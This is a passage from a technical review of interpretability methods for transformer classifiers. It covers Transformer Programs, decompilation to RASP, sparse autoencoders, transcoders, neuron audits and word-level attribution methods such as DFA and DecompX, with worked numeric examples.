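*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) retrained both kinds of model. The program still led on entities, with an F1 of 75.8 against 66.6. On TREC, the program moved ahead of the standard transformer, with 84.2% against 83.4%. The standard transformer had scored 88.6% in the original experiments. Since retraining can move a baseline by five points, differences of one or two points in the table are not worth interpreting.

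### Where training fails

The harder problem is getting training to find a good program. A person can write a correct string-reversal program using two layers with one head each. A model of that size, trained from a random start on strings of up to 16 tokens with 16 symbols, reached about 24% accuracy. When Friedman and colleagues set the wiring of the correct solution by hand and let training find the rest, accuracy rose to 99.9% in two of three runs and 80.8% in the third.

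They repeated the experiment with one component at a time left random. When the feed-forward layer's choice of inputs was random, accuracy stayed around 95%. When one attention component was random, accuracy fell to between 14% and 44% in three of the four cases. So the architecture could represent the solution, but gradient descent couldn't find the attention pattern. On the hardest versions of the algorithmic tasks, with larger vocabularies and longer inputs, Transformer Programs fell more than 50 points behind standard transformers.

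Making the choices discrete can also destroy a solution that training has already found. In one addition run in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026), the model with blended choices got 90.5% of its answers completely right partway through training. The program extracted from that checkpoint got 14.2% right. Lowering the temperature further helped, but the run still finished at 56.1%. An explanation read from the program describes the program exactly, but the program may be much less accurate than the blended model it came from.

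Lee and colleagues also show that the usual scores overstate how well these models perform. On ranking symbols by frequency, the best baseline got 82.9% of output tokens right but only 16.5% of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%.

### A correct feature that supports a wrong answer

Even a readable program can be hard to understand as a whole. Lai-Dang and colleagues counted 5,520 lines for the TREC classifier, using a measure based on active rules and branches. Lee and colleagues inspected two frequency-ranking programs, each with over 2,000 lines of Python and 96 attention and feed-forward components. They could explain individual errors in the programs but did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

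One of those errors shows what a class-score split can do in such a program. The input was 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, and the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1. The program answered 4, 4, 1. At the second output position, a head that counts the 4s had returned the right count of four. Its contribution was nevertheless what tipped the answer:

| Contribution at the second position | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | 4 minus 3 |
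|---|---|---|---|
| Count of the 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 | +7.139 |
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 | −0.097 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 | +7.043 |

(The last digits differ slightly because of rounding.) The count lowers the score for answer 4 by 1.4 but lowers the score for 3 far more, so the contrast between the two scores shows that the count favors 4 over 3. This is more useful than looking at the score for 4 alone, where the count appears to be evidence against 4. Without the count's contribution, the correct answer would have been narrowly ahead.

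The fault therefore lies in how the classifier weights the count, and no single weight could work well. In the code, the head supplies the same count of 4s to the first and second output positions, so the count can't indicate which of the two should contain the 4. Lee and colleagues later examined a program trained with more tied examples, a larger training set and a different random seed. It answered 4, 1, 1. A head had correctly counted the 3s, but the count's contribution again put a wrong answer ahead of the right one.

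They caution that subtracting a term from the class score does not remove the feature from the program, because later operations may also use the count. The code shows those other uses, but someone still has to trace them through 96 components.

Readable programs can be searched for errors with a logical solver, which is out of reach for most classifiers. One program for counting how often each symbol occurs answered every sampled test sequence correctly, but a solver found that it failed on seven copies of the symbol 4. It counted seven but answered six, because no training example had required the label seven and its classifier therefore lacked one. After Lee and colleagues added examples with large counts, all five retrained models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs. The solver's running time grows quickly with sequence length. On a related task, it needed about 100 minutes for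 sequences of seven tokens, including the start token, and hadn't finished after eight hours for sequences of eight.

### Attempts to loosen the constraints

Lai-Dang and colleagues tried to make the programs both more capable and shorter. Their heads mix the one-to-one table with graded attention scores:

$$A = g\,A_{\text{table}} + (1-g)\,A_{\text{score}}.$$

A small network sets the gate $g$ according to how uncertain the table-based attention is. The method also changes the training procedure so that choices become sparse sooner. On TREC, the number of lines fell from 5,520 to 827, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%. The reductions were smaller on the other datasets, from 3,065 to 1,954 lines on Subj and from 1,881 to 1,790 on AG News, with accuracy within two points of the original method.

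A shorter program isn't necessarily easier to read. Friedman and colleagues had considered graded scores but left them out because a reader would need to know how each query value ranks every possible key value, not just which one it matches. The accuracy gains have also been hard to reproduce. Lai-Dang and colleagues reported that accuracy on frequency ranking rose from 76.4% to 80.8% of tokens. When Lee and colleagues implemented the same changes in their own setup, average accuracy over five runs fell from 81.8% to 65.0%.

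*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, which replaces the lists of values with ordinary numbers. Its attention heads only copy a number from one position to another, and small feed-forward modules do arithmetic on two numbers at a time. A search program then looks for a formula that fits each module. For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the extracted code simplifies to the correct formula, $x_t+x_{t-1}-2x_tx_{t-1}$. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks.

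This is easier to read than a list of 32 word groups, but it comes from tasks that have a short formula to find. Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks partly for that reason, and they state that the design trades expressive power for interpretability. They did not test the design on text. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows. As of late 2026, the published readable-by-design models in this line are still small, and the text classifiers among them handle sentences of at most 64 words.

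### Extracting a program from an ordinary transformer

Decompilation does not require the special architecture. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style transformers in the standard way, then tried to turn them into programs.

The first step rewrites the whole network as a program in a version of RASP that keeps softmax attention. The program starts with two variables, the token and its position. Each head then computes a weighted average of each existing variable, and each average becomes a new variable. At the end, every variable contributes separately to the output scores. This is the same additive split as before, but most of the parts are now expressed in terms of tokens and positions, which a person can read, instead of directions in a hidden space.

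The translation is exact only if layer normalisation is linear. Splitting a single score only requires holding the normalisation scale fixed at its value for one input, but Huang and colleagues need one constant scale that works for all inputs. They considered this reasonable because Baroni and colleagues had removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 models by fine-tuning, with little loss of performance. Among Huang and colleagues' own small models, the assumption mostly held for those that also worked on inputs longer than any in training.

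The resulting program has 56 lines for a model with one layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 for a model with four such layers. Each head can carry forward every existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five in each layer, and treating the inputs of the feed-forward layer separately doubles that number. Two variables become 20 after the first layer, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000. The number of lines grows even faster because attention has to compare pairs of variables.

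Huang and colleagues then prune the model's connections. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to keep the output close to the original model's, with a penalty for every connection that stays open. They prune groups of connections in stages, so they never have to write out the full program. They also try to replace the remaining matrices and feed-forward operations with simple ones from a library, such as "key equals query" or "key is the position before the query".

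The 56-line and 16-million-line programs for finding the most frequent character in a string both shrank to three lines. The short program averages the tokens into a table of frequencies and uses these as the scores. This is a small classification task, and the explanation covers every input instead of one prediction.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the original model on at least 90% of sampled inputs, at every position scored in training. They then take the shortest program that qualifies. This threshold seems sensible for describing the algorithm a model has learned, but it is loose for explaining a particular prediction, because the program may disagree with the model on up to one input in ten. Before using the program to explain a prediction, one would at least have to check that it agrees with the model on that input.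 Even if it does, the two may have computed the answer differently.

The success of decompilation depended strongly on whether the model had learned a rule that extends to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained on sequences of up to about 50 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 150. Models for eight algorithmic tasks passed this test at some setting and could be decompiled, while models for three other tasks failed the test and could not be decompiled. On formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, decompilation worked for 9 of the 14 models that handled longer inputs and for none of the 3 that didn't. One of the failures was a model for brackets nested up to three deep, whose layer normalisation could not be made linear, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve.

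Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on models that don't generalise to longer inputs to the models themselves, which probably rely on a tangle of heuristics that no short program describes. They also acknowledge that the method can miss an existing short program if normalisation is too far from linear or a feed-forward layer can't be split by input. Restricting the comparison to training lengths made some, but not all, of the failed models decompilable.

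None of the decompiled models handles natural language. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, given the variety of text it learns from, though parts of one might. A classifier fine-tuned from BERT also builds on training with varied text. Anyone who wants named features from such a classifier has to look for them in its existing hidden vectors.

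## Getting named features from an ordinary trained classifier

An analyst can split a classifier fine-tuned from BERT into its attention heads and neurons without further training, but still has to name them. The smaller BERT has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. If the analyst holds the normalisation scales fixed, the outputs of these units at the scored position, together with the embeddings and biases, add up exactly to the final vector.

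A whole attention head usually can't be given a single feature name. Some heads in CLIP specialise in colours or places, but others have no clear role. A head may also carry different information on different inputs, such as "how" to CLS in one question and a place name in the next. A large contribution from a head therefore shows which component supplied the evidence, but not what the evidence was.

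Neurons are finer, but for years many researchers considered them uninterpretable. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. This works as long as only a few of the concepts occur at once. If that is right, directions are the units to name, and finding them requires a second network.

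### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a hidden vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the standard form, which Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, applies to image classifiers, the equations are

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_k f_k\,d_k.$$

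The first equation gives every feature an activation $f_k$, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The second multiplies each activation by that feature's direction $d_k$ and adds up the results. The dictionary typically has 8 to 64 times as many features as the vector has coordinates, so at least 6,144 for BERT's 768. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_k f_k.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any one input. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the $K$ largest activations. Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and labels the feature.

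To split a class contrast, let $e=x-\hat x$ be the reconstruction error and $\Delta w=w_c-w_{c'}$ the difference between the two classes' weights. Substituting $x=\hat x+e$ gives

$$z_c-z_{c'}=\sum_k f_k\,(d_k\cdot\Delta w)\;+\;e\cdot\Delta w\;+\;b_{\text{dec}}\cdot\Delta w+(b_c-b_{c'}).$$

The first sum splits the contrast among the features, and $e\cdot\Delta w$ is the error's contribution. The equation holds however poorly the SAE reconstructs the vector, because $e$ contains whatever the features leave out. If the classifier normalises the final vector, training the SAE on the normalised version makes the fixed-scale repair unnecessary.

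The SAE also needs training vectors from the scored position. A classifier that averages over positions provides one vector per token, but one that reads CLS provides only one per text, so a labelled dataset of a few thousand sentences is far too small for the CLS classifier. The SAE can also be trained on unlabelled text.

### When the error is as large as the top feature

In this example with invented numbers, a classifier labels a question NUM rather than LOC, $\Delta w$ has length 1, and all biases are zero.

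| Part of the final vector | Activation | Dot product with $\Delta w$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asks for a quantity" | 8 | +0.15 | +1.2 |
| "Mentions people" | 5 | +0.06 | +0.3 |
| "Geography" | 6 | −0.15 | −0.9 |
| Reconstruction error | | | +1.2 |
| Total | | | +1.8 |

The named features supply only +0.6 of the +1.8, even though this autoencoder is excellent by the usual measure of reconstruction error. If the three directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared length of the reconstruction is 64 + 25 + 36 = 125. An error vector of length 2 has a squared length of 4, about 3% as much, and it contributes +1.2 if the cosine of its angle to $\Delta w$ is 0.6. Training penalises the length of the error without using the class weights, so a short error vector can still point largely in the direction that decides the label.

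An honest analyst lists the error separately and states that the named features account for a third of the contrast. Rescaling the features until they add up to 1.8 would credit them with evidence that nobody has identified. To check whether the prediction depends on the error, the analyst can give the classifier $\hat x$ in place of $x$. Here the label stays NUM, but the odds of NUM over LOC fall from about 6 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, so the features support the label but don't explain the model's confidence. If the label had changed, no ranking of the features would have explained the original prediction, and the analyst would do better to go back to heads and neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the error alongside the SAE features when ranking units by importance, so a large error shows up in the ranking.

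Errors of this size are realistic. Šula's autoencoders for an X-ray classifier captured 96.3% of the variance in layer 1 but only 89.2% in layer 10. At 89.2%, the error is about a third as long as the vector's typical deviation from its mean. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports worse results for a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of features for all layers at once. It replaced activations in a small story-writing model with their reconstructions and scored the result on a scale where 1 means no harm and 0 means as much harm as deleting the layer's feed-forward output. The score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The crosscoder had only twice as many features as coordinates, so a larger one might do better. But both sets of reconstructions were worst at the end of the network, where class scores are read.

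### Transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse replacement for a feed-forward layer. It takes the layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output as a sum of a few directions, so it models the layer's computation, while an SAE describes only a vector. This makes transcoder features easier to trace backwards. A feature from an SAE on the layer's output depends on the layer's input through thousands of nonlinear neurons, but a transcoder feature's activation is a linear function of that input followed by one simple nonlinearity. The dot products used to split a class score can therefore also split an active transcoder feature among the upstream components that contributed to it.

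Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as finding features first and then the circuits through which they interact. Transcoders suit the second step, but their error is harder to interpret than an SAE's because it is the part of the model's computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce. Transcoders also don't cover attention, so attention outputs need a separate SAE.

### Features several layers below the classifier

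The class weights don't apply directly to a feature in a middle layer. The gradient of the class contrast $m$ with respect to the vector at that layer takes their place:

$$\text{contribution}_k\approx f_k\,(d_k\cdot\nabla_x m).$$

The formula is exact at the last layer, where the gradient equals $\Delta w$. At earlier layers, it assumes that the contrast keeps changing at its current rate as the feature shrinks to zero. This can make a feature whose effect has levelled off look unimportant. For example, if the contrast depends on one feature through $\tanh(f)$ and the activation is 2, the slope is only 0.07, so the formula gives a contribution of 0.14, although removing the feature would lower the contrast by 0.96.

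Integrated gradients averages the slope along the way from zero to the actual activation:

$$\text{contribution}_k=f_k\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_k}\bigg|_{f_k\to\alpha f_k}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example this gives 0.96. If only one feature moves, the integral always equals the effect of removing that feature, but this requires a separate set of runs for each of thousands of features. Moving all features of a layer together takes less computation. Their contributions then add up to the total change, apart from the error of sampling only a few points along the path, but each contribution no longer equals the effect of removing its feature alone. The intermediate vectors may also be unlike any that real text produces.

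Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP, which needs only one backward pass, than from sampling ten points. RelP freezes the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the feed-forward gates at their values for the given input, then multiplies each activation by its gradient through this simplified model. Because the attention weights are frozen, RelP's scores leave out any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends.

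All these methods assign one number to each feature, but later layers often respond to combinations of features. In the unmodified crosscoder from *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the largest feature at a neuron made up, on average, only 30% of the neuron's summed feature sizes. An extra training penalty raised that share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, which suggests that some of the entanglement comes from the dictionary rather than the model.

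### Two medical classifiers

Šula used SAE features to attribute the predictions of an image transformer that classifies chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or healthy with 95.4% accuracy. The SAEs had 49,152 features, with at most 128 active per patch. For each patch, Šula multiplied every feature's activation by its gradient and added up the products. Šula used these sums to adjust the patch weights in TransMM, an existing heat-map method that combines attention weights with their gradients. As a control, Šula paired each activation with the direction of a different, randomly chosen feature.

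| Test on X-rays | TransMM | With SAE features | With shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of patch scores with the effect of removing patches (higher is better) | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Agreement between the ranking of patch groups and their effects (higher is better) | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| Score remaining as the top patches disappear (lower is better) | 93.17 | 83.06 | 96.66 |

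The method also did best on endoscopy images and everyday photographs, though one of the gains there was too small to be statistically significant. Šula concludes from the control that the semantic structure of the features is essential. The algebra allows a more modest reading. With $g$ for the gradient at a patch,

$$\sum_k f_k\,(d_k\cdot g)=g\cdot\sum_k f_k d_k=g\cdot(\hat x-b_{\text{dec}}).$$

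Summing the contributions discards the individual features and leaves the gradient times the reconstructed vector. The plain product $g\cdot x$ needs no SAE and differs from this sum only by the constant term and the reconstruction error. The control shuffles the feature directions, which ruins both the reconstruction and the features' meanings, so it can't separate the two effects. The thesis's other variants, which use activations alone or gradients alone, can't separate them either. The heat maps did improve, but the improvement may not be due to the features having nameable meanings.

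Šula names some features in examples from everyday photographs. One feature responds to faces and lowered the weight of face patches in pictures labelled "academic gown". Šula drew the examples from the 100 images with the largest improvements, and many other features remained hard to interpret.

In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls, using patient records converted to text. The classifier's accuracy was 72.4%. They trained an SAE on its last layer and ran six attribution methods with and without the SAE. They then trained another transformer to produce one consensus explanation, with a final score for each token.

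Their main measure is stability, meaning how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so lower values are better. For the consensus explanation, adding the SAE lowered it from 5.05 to 1.62 for Alzheimer's patients and from 5.07 to 1.00 for controls. For plain gradient times activation, it stayed at about 5.6. The gain therefore depends on the trained explainer, whose training objective includes the stability measures. The consensus explanations also became more diffuse, with a concentration score of 0.27 instead of 0.42.

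Stability is a weak test of an explanation, because a method that highlighted the same tokens for every patient would be perfectly stable but useless to a doctor. Mamalakis and colleagues also gave the highlighted tokens to ChatGPT-5.1, which found clinically coherent patterns in the SAE versions and mostly artefacts, such as instruction counts, in the version without an SAE. This shows that the SAE highlights are easier to interpret, but ChatGPT's interpretation is poor evidence of what ModernBERT relied on. Two SAE versions of the framework give different explanations for the healthy controls. One mainly highlights a questionnaire about daily activities, while the other adds demographic data and a word-learning test.

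### SAE features against probes and neurons

Simpler tools are usually better than sparse dictionaries at detecting a concept that someone has already defined. The standard one is a probe, a linear classifier trained on hidden vectors with labelled examples. Arora and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, note that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reaches a similar conclusion about practical uses such as lie detection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons also usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels, though better than keyword search.

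Performing worse than a probe matters less for attribution, because a probe for "asks for a quantity" supplies only one direction, which the analyst had to think of beforehand, and leaves the rest of the vector unnamed. Neurons are a stronger alternative than probes, because they need no additional training and have no reconstruction error.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on a task much like a class contrast. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between verb forms such as "has" and "have" after phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers ranked the units by importance, kept the top ones, replaced the rest with their averages and measured how much of the contrast remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, and SAE features required roughly as many units. Neurons had looked far worse in earlier comparisons because those used the coordinates of the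 feed-forward layer's output instead of the neurons' own activations, and the task requires about 100 times as many of those coordinates. However, the evidence comes from four sets of template sentences about grammar, and even a small set of neurons may not be possible to name.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be named. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and found that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A famous neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and had long served as proof that neurons mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata now interprets it as a detector of pointed, V-shaped contours, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the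 Researcher*.

How much this changes depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata concedes that the percentage varies with that choice and with how many weak activations one includes. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considers the definition too loose. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of 500 sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, are now found to have one main meaning, whereas Cammarata's 2023 project could interpret 1.7%. Better tools explain part of that increase, but the 2023 project also used a different measure, the quality of automatically written explanations.

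The most relevant result for explaining a single prediction comes from Anthropic's fellows programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that can contribute two concepts does little harm to a local explanation if it contributes only one of them on that input. The disagreement with other groups is therefore smaller than it looks. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still call neurons polysemantic, and *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the inputs that activate a single neuron into separate clusters of meaning, but both papers concern what a neuron does across many contexts.

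Neurons are therefore a sensible first choice for the feed-forward part of a class score, with SAEs as the second choice where the neurons are hard to name. These audits cover generative language models, so their percentages may not carry over to a fine-tuned BERT. Neurons also don't help with what attention heads write at the scored position. In a CLS classifier, all the information about the text reaches that position through those heads.

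### How a feature's name can mislead

The sparsity penalty can favour features that combine concepts over features that represent them separately. Suppose "asks for a quantity" and "opens with *how many*" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a question contains both with strength 1. Two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. One feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with an activation, and therefore a penalty, of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Training therefore tends to give a frequent combination its own feature, and the general quantity feature may then stay at zero on questions that begin with "how many", an effect called absorption. A reader who saw no contribution from the quantity feature would wrongly conclude that the request for a quantity had not affected the prediction.

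A related problem is splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. In the invented table above, "asks for a quantity" has the largest contribution of the named features, at +1.2. If a larger dictionary split it into two features contributing +0.6 each, "geography" at −0.9 would become the largest in magnitude, although the classifier had not changed. Grouping features with similar directions before ranking them reduces both problems.

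Two SAEs trained on the same vectors from different random starts may find different features, because many dictionaries reconstruct the vectors about equally well. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results. A cautious analyst trains several dictionaries and relies on a feature only if its direction and contribution recur across them. Neurons don't vary this way because they are part of the classifier.

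Labels can be misleading for any unit, because people usually write them from the examples that activate the unit most strongly, and the activation in the prediction being explained may be much weaker. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weak activations include stories of other voyages and steam engines. Astral Codex Ten mentions a feature labelled "God" that might also activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. A label therefore has to be checked on examples with about the same activation as the prediction being explained.

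Published accuracy figures can overstate how good labels are. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a language model descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's predictions of whether a neuron would fire in a passage were 95% accurate, but the comparison was with random text, so a label that is much too broad could pass the test. In a harder test, they deleted a neuron and replaced it with activations predicted token by token from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

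A unit's label may also describe what activates the unit but not what it does. Shone and Dunlap show a neuron that adds "John" both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automatically written description doesn't mention the name. In a classifier, a unit's dot product with the class weights at least gives its direct effect on each class score, so an explanation can report that effect next to the description of what activates the unit.

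A feature can be most active away from the part of the input that caused it to activate. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained SAEs on each layer of a CLIP image encoder and traced feature activations back to the patches that caused them. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but it was activated by spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture. Among the first 100 features of each layer, which they inspected by hand, such displaced features were rare before layer 9 and made up about 14% in layer 22. When they rebuilt images patch by patch on a blank canvas, the patches found by tracing restored more of a feature's activation than the patches where it had been strongest. Text classifiers mix information between positions in the same way, so the token where a feature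 is most active may not be the word that activated it.

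## Tracing an attention feature back to its source words

A feature such as "asks for a quantity" at CLS describes the information that reached the scored position, but doesn't identify the words it came from. In a Transformer Program, the source is a single position. An ordinary head mixes values from many positions, and the information may have passed through several positions before it reached the last head.

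### One attention layer

Direct feature attribution (DFA) covers the simplest case, a feature on the output of one attention layer. It treats the attention weights from this forward pass as constants, so each head's output is a plain weighted sum. For feature $k$ of a sparse autoencoder at position $i$, the activation before the ReLU is

$$f_k^{\text{pre}}=\sum_h\sum_j a^h_{ij}\,(x_jW_V^h)\cdot u_{k,h}+b_k,$$

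where $u_{k,h}$ is the part of the feature's encoder weights that reads head $h$, and $b_k$ is a bias. Each term in the double sum is the contribution of source position $j$ through head $h$. Adding up the heads gives one number per position.

Suppose a single head writes the feature "asks for a quantity" at CLS for the question "How many people live in the world?" The numbers in the table are invented, and the words it omits get almost no attention.

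| Source position | Attention weight | Value as the feature reads it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "?" | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| "How" | 0.20 | 6 | +1.2 |
| "many" | 0.15 | 4 | +0.6 |
| "people" | 0.05 | −2 | −0.1 |
| Encoder bias | | | −0.2 |
| Activation | | | 1.5 |

The question mark gets 60% of the attention but contributes nothing because its value vector is perpendicular to the direction the feature reads. A heat map of attention weights would show it as the most important token.

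The same split applies to the class contrast. If each unit of the feature adds 0.8 to NUM minus LOC, the feature contributes +1.2. Of this, +0.96 comes from "How", +0.48 from "many", −0.08 from "people" and −0.16 from the bias. The sum is exact only because the attention weights are held constant, so it leaves out any influence the words had on those weights.

### Autoencoders for attention outputs

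DFA comes from work on language models. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention layers of models with up to two billion parameters. The input to each SAE is the concatenated outputs of all heads in a layer, before the matrix $W_O$ mixes them. A feature can therefore combine several heads, and an analyst can still see how much each head contributed to it.

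The researchers trained one SAE per layer of GPT-2 Small. On average, between 3 and 21 features were active, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's attention output with its reconstruction preserved 76% to 99% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, where deleting the output counts as 0%. The researchers inspected 30 random features per layer and could interpret about 80% of them. Results were worse in the one layer they tested in the larger Gemma-2B, where the reconstruction preserved 75% of the contribution and they could interpret 66% of the features.

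Many of these features describe something that happened earlier in the text. One is active when a token that came before "board" appears again, such as the second "black" in "blackboard: shared black". The current token alone can't explain why such a feature is active, so the attribution also needs to identify the earlier tokens responsible. Naming whole attention heads would be a poor substitute, since Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles.

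In a later layer, the vector at a source position already contains information from other positions, so recursive DFA repeats the procedure. It splits that vector into features, attributes each feature to the earlier components that contributed to it, and continues from any attention feature it finds. It keeps the normalisation scales fixed throughout.

A published trace of GPT-2 Small uses the prompt "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model correctly continues with "he". The trace starts with a layer-10 attention feature at the end of the prompt that promotes "he" and "his". DFA attributes this feature mainly to the position of "is" rather than "Dave". One feature at "is" responds to words that follow a name. Part of that feature comes from attention in layer 2, where the strongest feature means roughly "the previous word is Dave". The information moved from "Dave" to "is"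 and then to the end of the prompt, so stopping the trace after one step would have wrongly identified "is" as the source.

The trace shows a plausible route, but not how much of the prediction depends on it. At "is", the SAE's reconstruction error contributed more than any named feature. The "follows a name" feature got most of its activation from the feed-forward layer in layer 5, but recursive DFA stops at feed-forward layers because their neurons are nonlinear. The analysts therefore followed a smaller branch that the method could trace. A transcoder could in principle continue the trace through the feed-forward layer, but it would add another reconstruction error.

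### Carrying every word through every layer

A different approach keeps the words separate from the beginning. Before the first layer, each position contains only its own embedding. DecompX, the method by Modarressi and colleagues, then splits the vector at every position into one part per input word:

$$x_i=\sum_k x_{i\Leftarrow k},$$

where $x_{i\Leftarrow k}$ is the part of the vector at position $i$ that came from word $k$. Attention with frozen weights moves these parts without merging them:

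$$x_{i\Leftarrow k}\;\to\; x_{i\Leftarrow k}+\sum_h\sum_j a^h_{ij}\,x_{j\Leftarrow k}\,W_V^hW_O^h .$$

The inner sum runs over all the positions that information from word $k$ could have passed through. Suppose the position of "many" contributes +1.2 to a feature at CLS. If an earlier head had copied information from "how" to that position, the decomposition might assign +0.9 to "how" and +0.3 to "many", while one step of DFA would assign the full +1.2 to "many".

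The parts then pass through layer normalisation with its scale fixed, and each neuron multiplies them by the slope $g(a)/a$, as in the classification head. Finally, the classification head converts the parts of the CLS vector into a positive or negative score for each word and class. To trace a feature instead of a class, the analyst replaces the class weights with the feature's encoder weights and stops at the feature's layer.

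Earlier methods saved work with a procedure called rollout, which reduces each layer to a table of non-negative weights between positions and multiplies the tables. This discards the direction of each contribution. If "how" reaches CLS by one route that adds 2 to the class contrast and another that subtracts 2, its total effect is zero, but rollout counts both routes toward its importance.

Modarressi and colleagues masked the words that each method ranked highest and measured the classifier's accuracy on the film-review dataset SST-2. Averaged over masking rates, accuracy fell to 40.8% with DecompX, 57.7% with ALTI, the best rollout method, and 64.5% with integrated gradients. DecompX also led on three other classification datasets. When the researchers kept only the top tenth of the words, accuracy fell 2.6 points from 92.9% with DecompX and 7.3 points with the next-best rollout method.

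The drawback is memory use. A text of $N$ tokens requires storing $N$ vectors at each of $N$ positions, which is about 200 million numbers per layer for a 512-token text in the smaller BERT.

### Who gets credit for a neuron

Attention is easy to split once its weights are constants. Neurons have no such natural split, because a neuron's output is a nonlinear function of a total. DecompX's slope divides the output in proportion to the inputs. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, carry parts forward in much the same way through generative language models, but with a different rule for neurons. If part $m$ adds $a_m$ to a neuron's input, its share of the output is

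$$\alpha_m=\frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'}e^{a_{m'}}}.$$

This softmax doesn't describe how the neuron works, because the model never computes it. Any other shares that sum to one would also preserve the total.

The table below uses an invented ReLU neuron with a total input of 1, so its output is also 1. The last column compares the neuron's output with and without each part.

| Part's input to the neuron | Proportional rule | Softmax rule | Effect of the part on the output |
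|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | +0.844 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.114 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +0.042 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | |

The proportional rule overstates the first part's contribution but gives every part the correct sign. The softmax rule is more accurate for the first part, but it assigns positive contributions to one part that had no effect and another that lowered the neuron's activation.

With the softmax, the total credit given to words that add nothing grows with the length of the text. If one word adds 2 to a neuron's input and 99 others add nothing, the proportional rule credits the whole output to that word, while the softmax gives it 7% and divides the rest equally among the others.

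The softmax shares also depend on choices that have no effect on the model. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but raises the first part's share from 84% to 98%. The result also depends on how the tokenizer splits words. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", Hong and colleagues report scores of 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36 for the three pieces of "Darrieux", which total 6.05. When they treat the surname as one part from the start, it scores 4.12. The proportional rule would give the same total either way.

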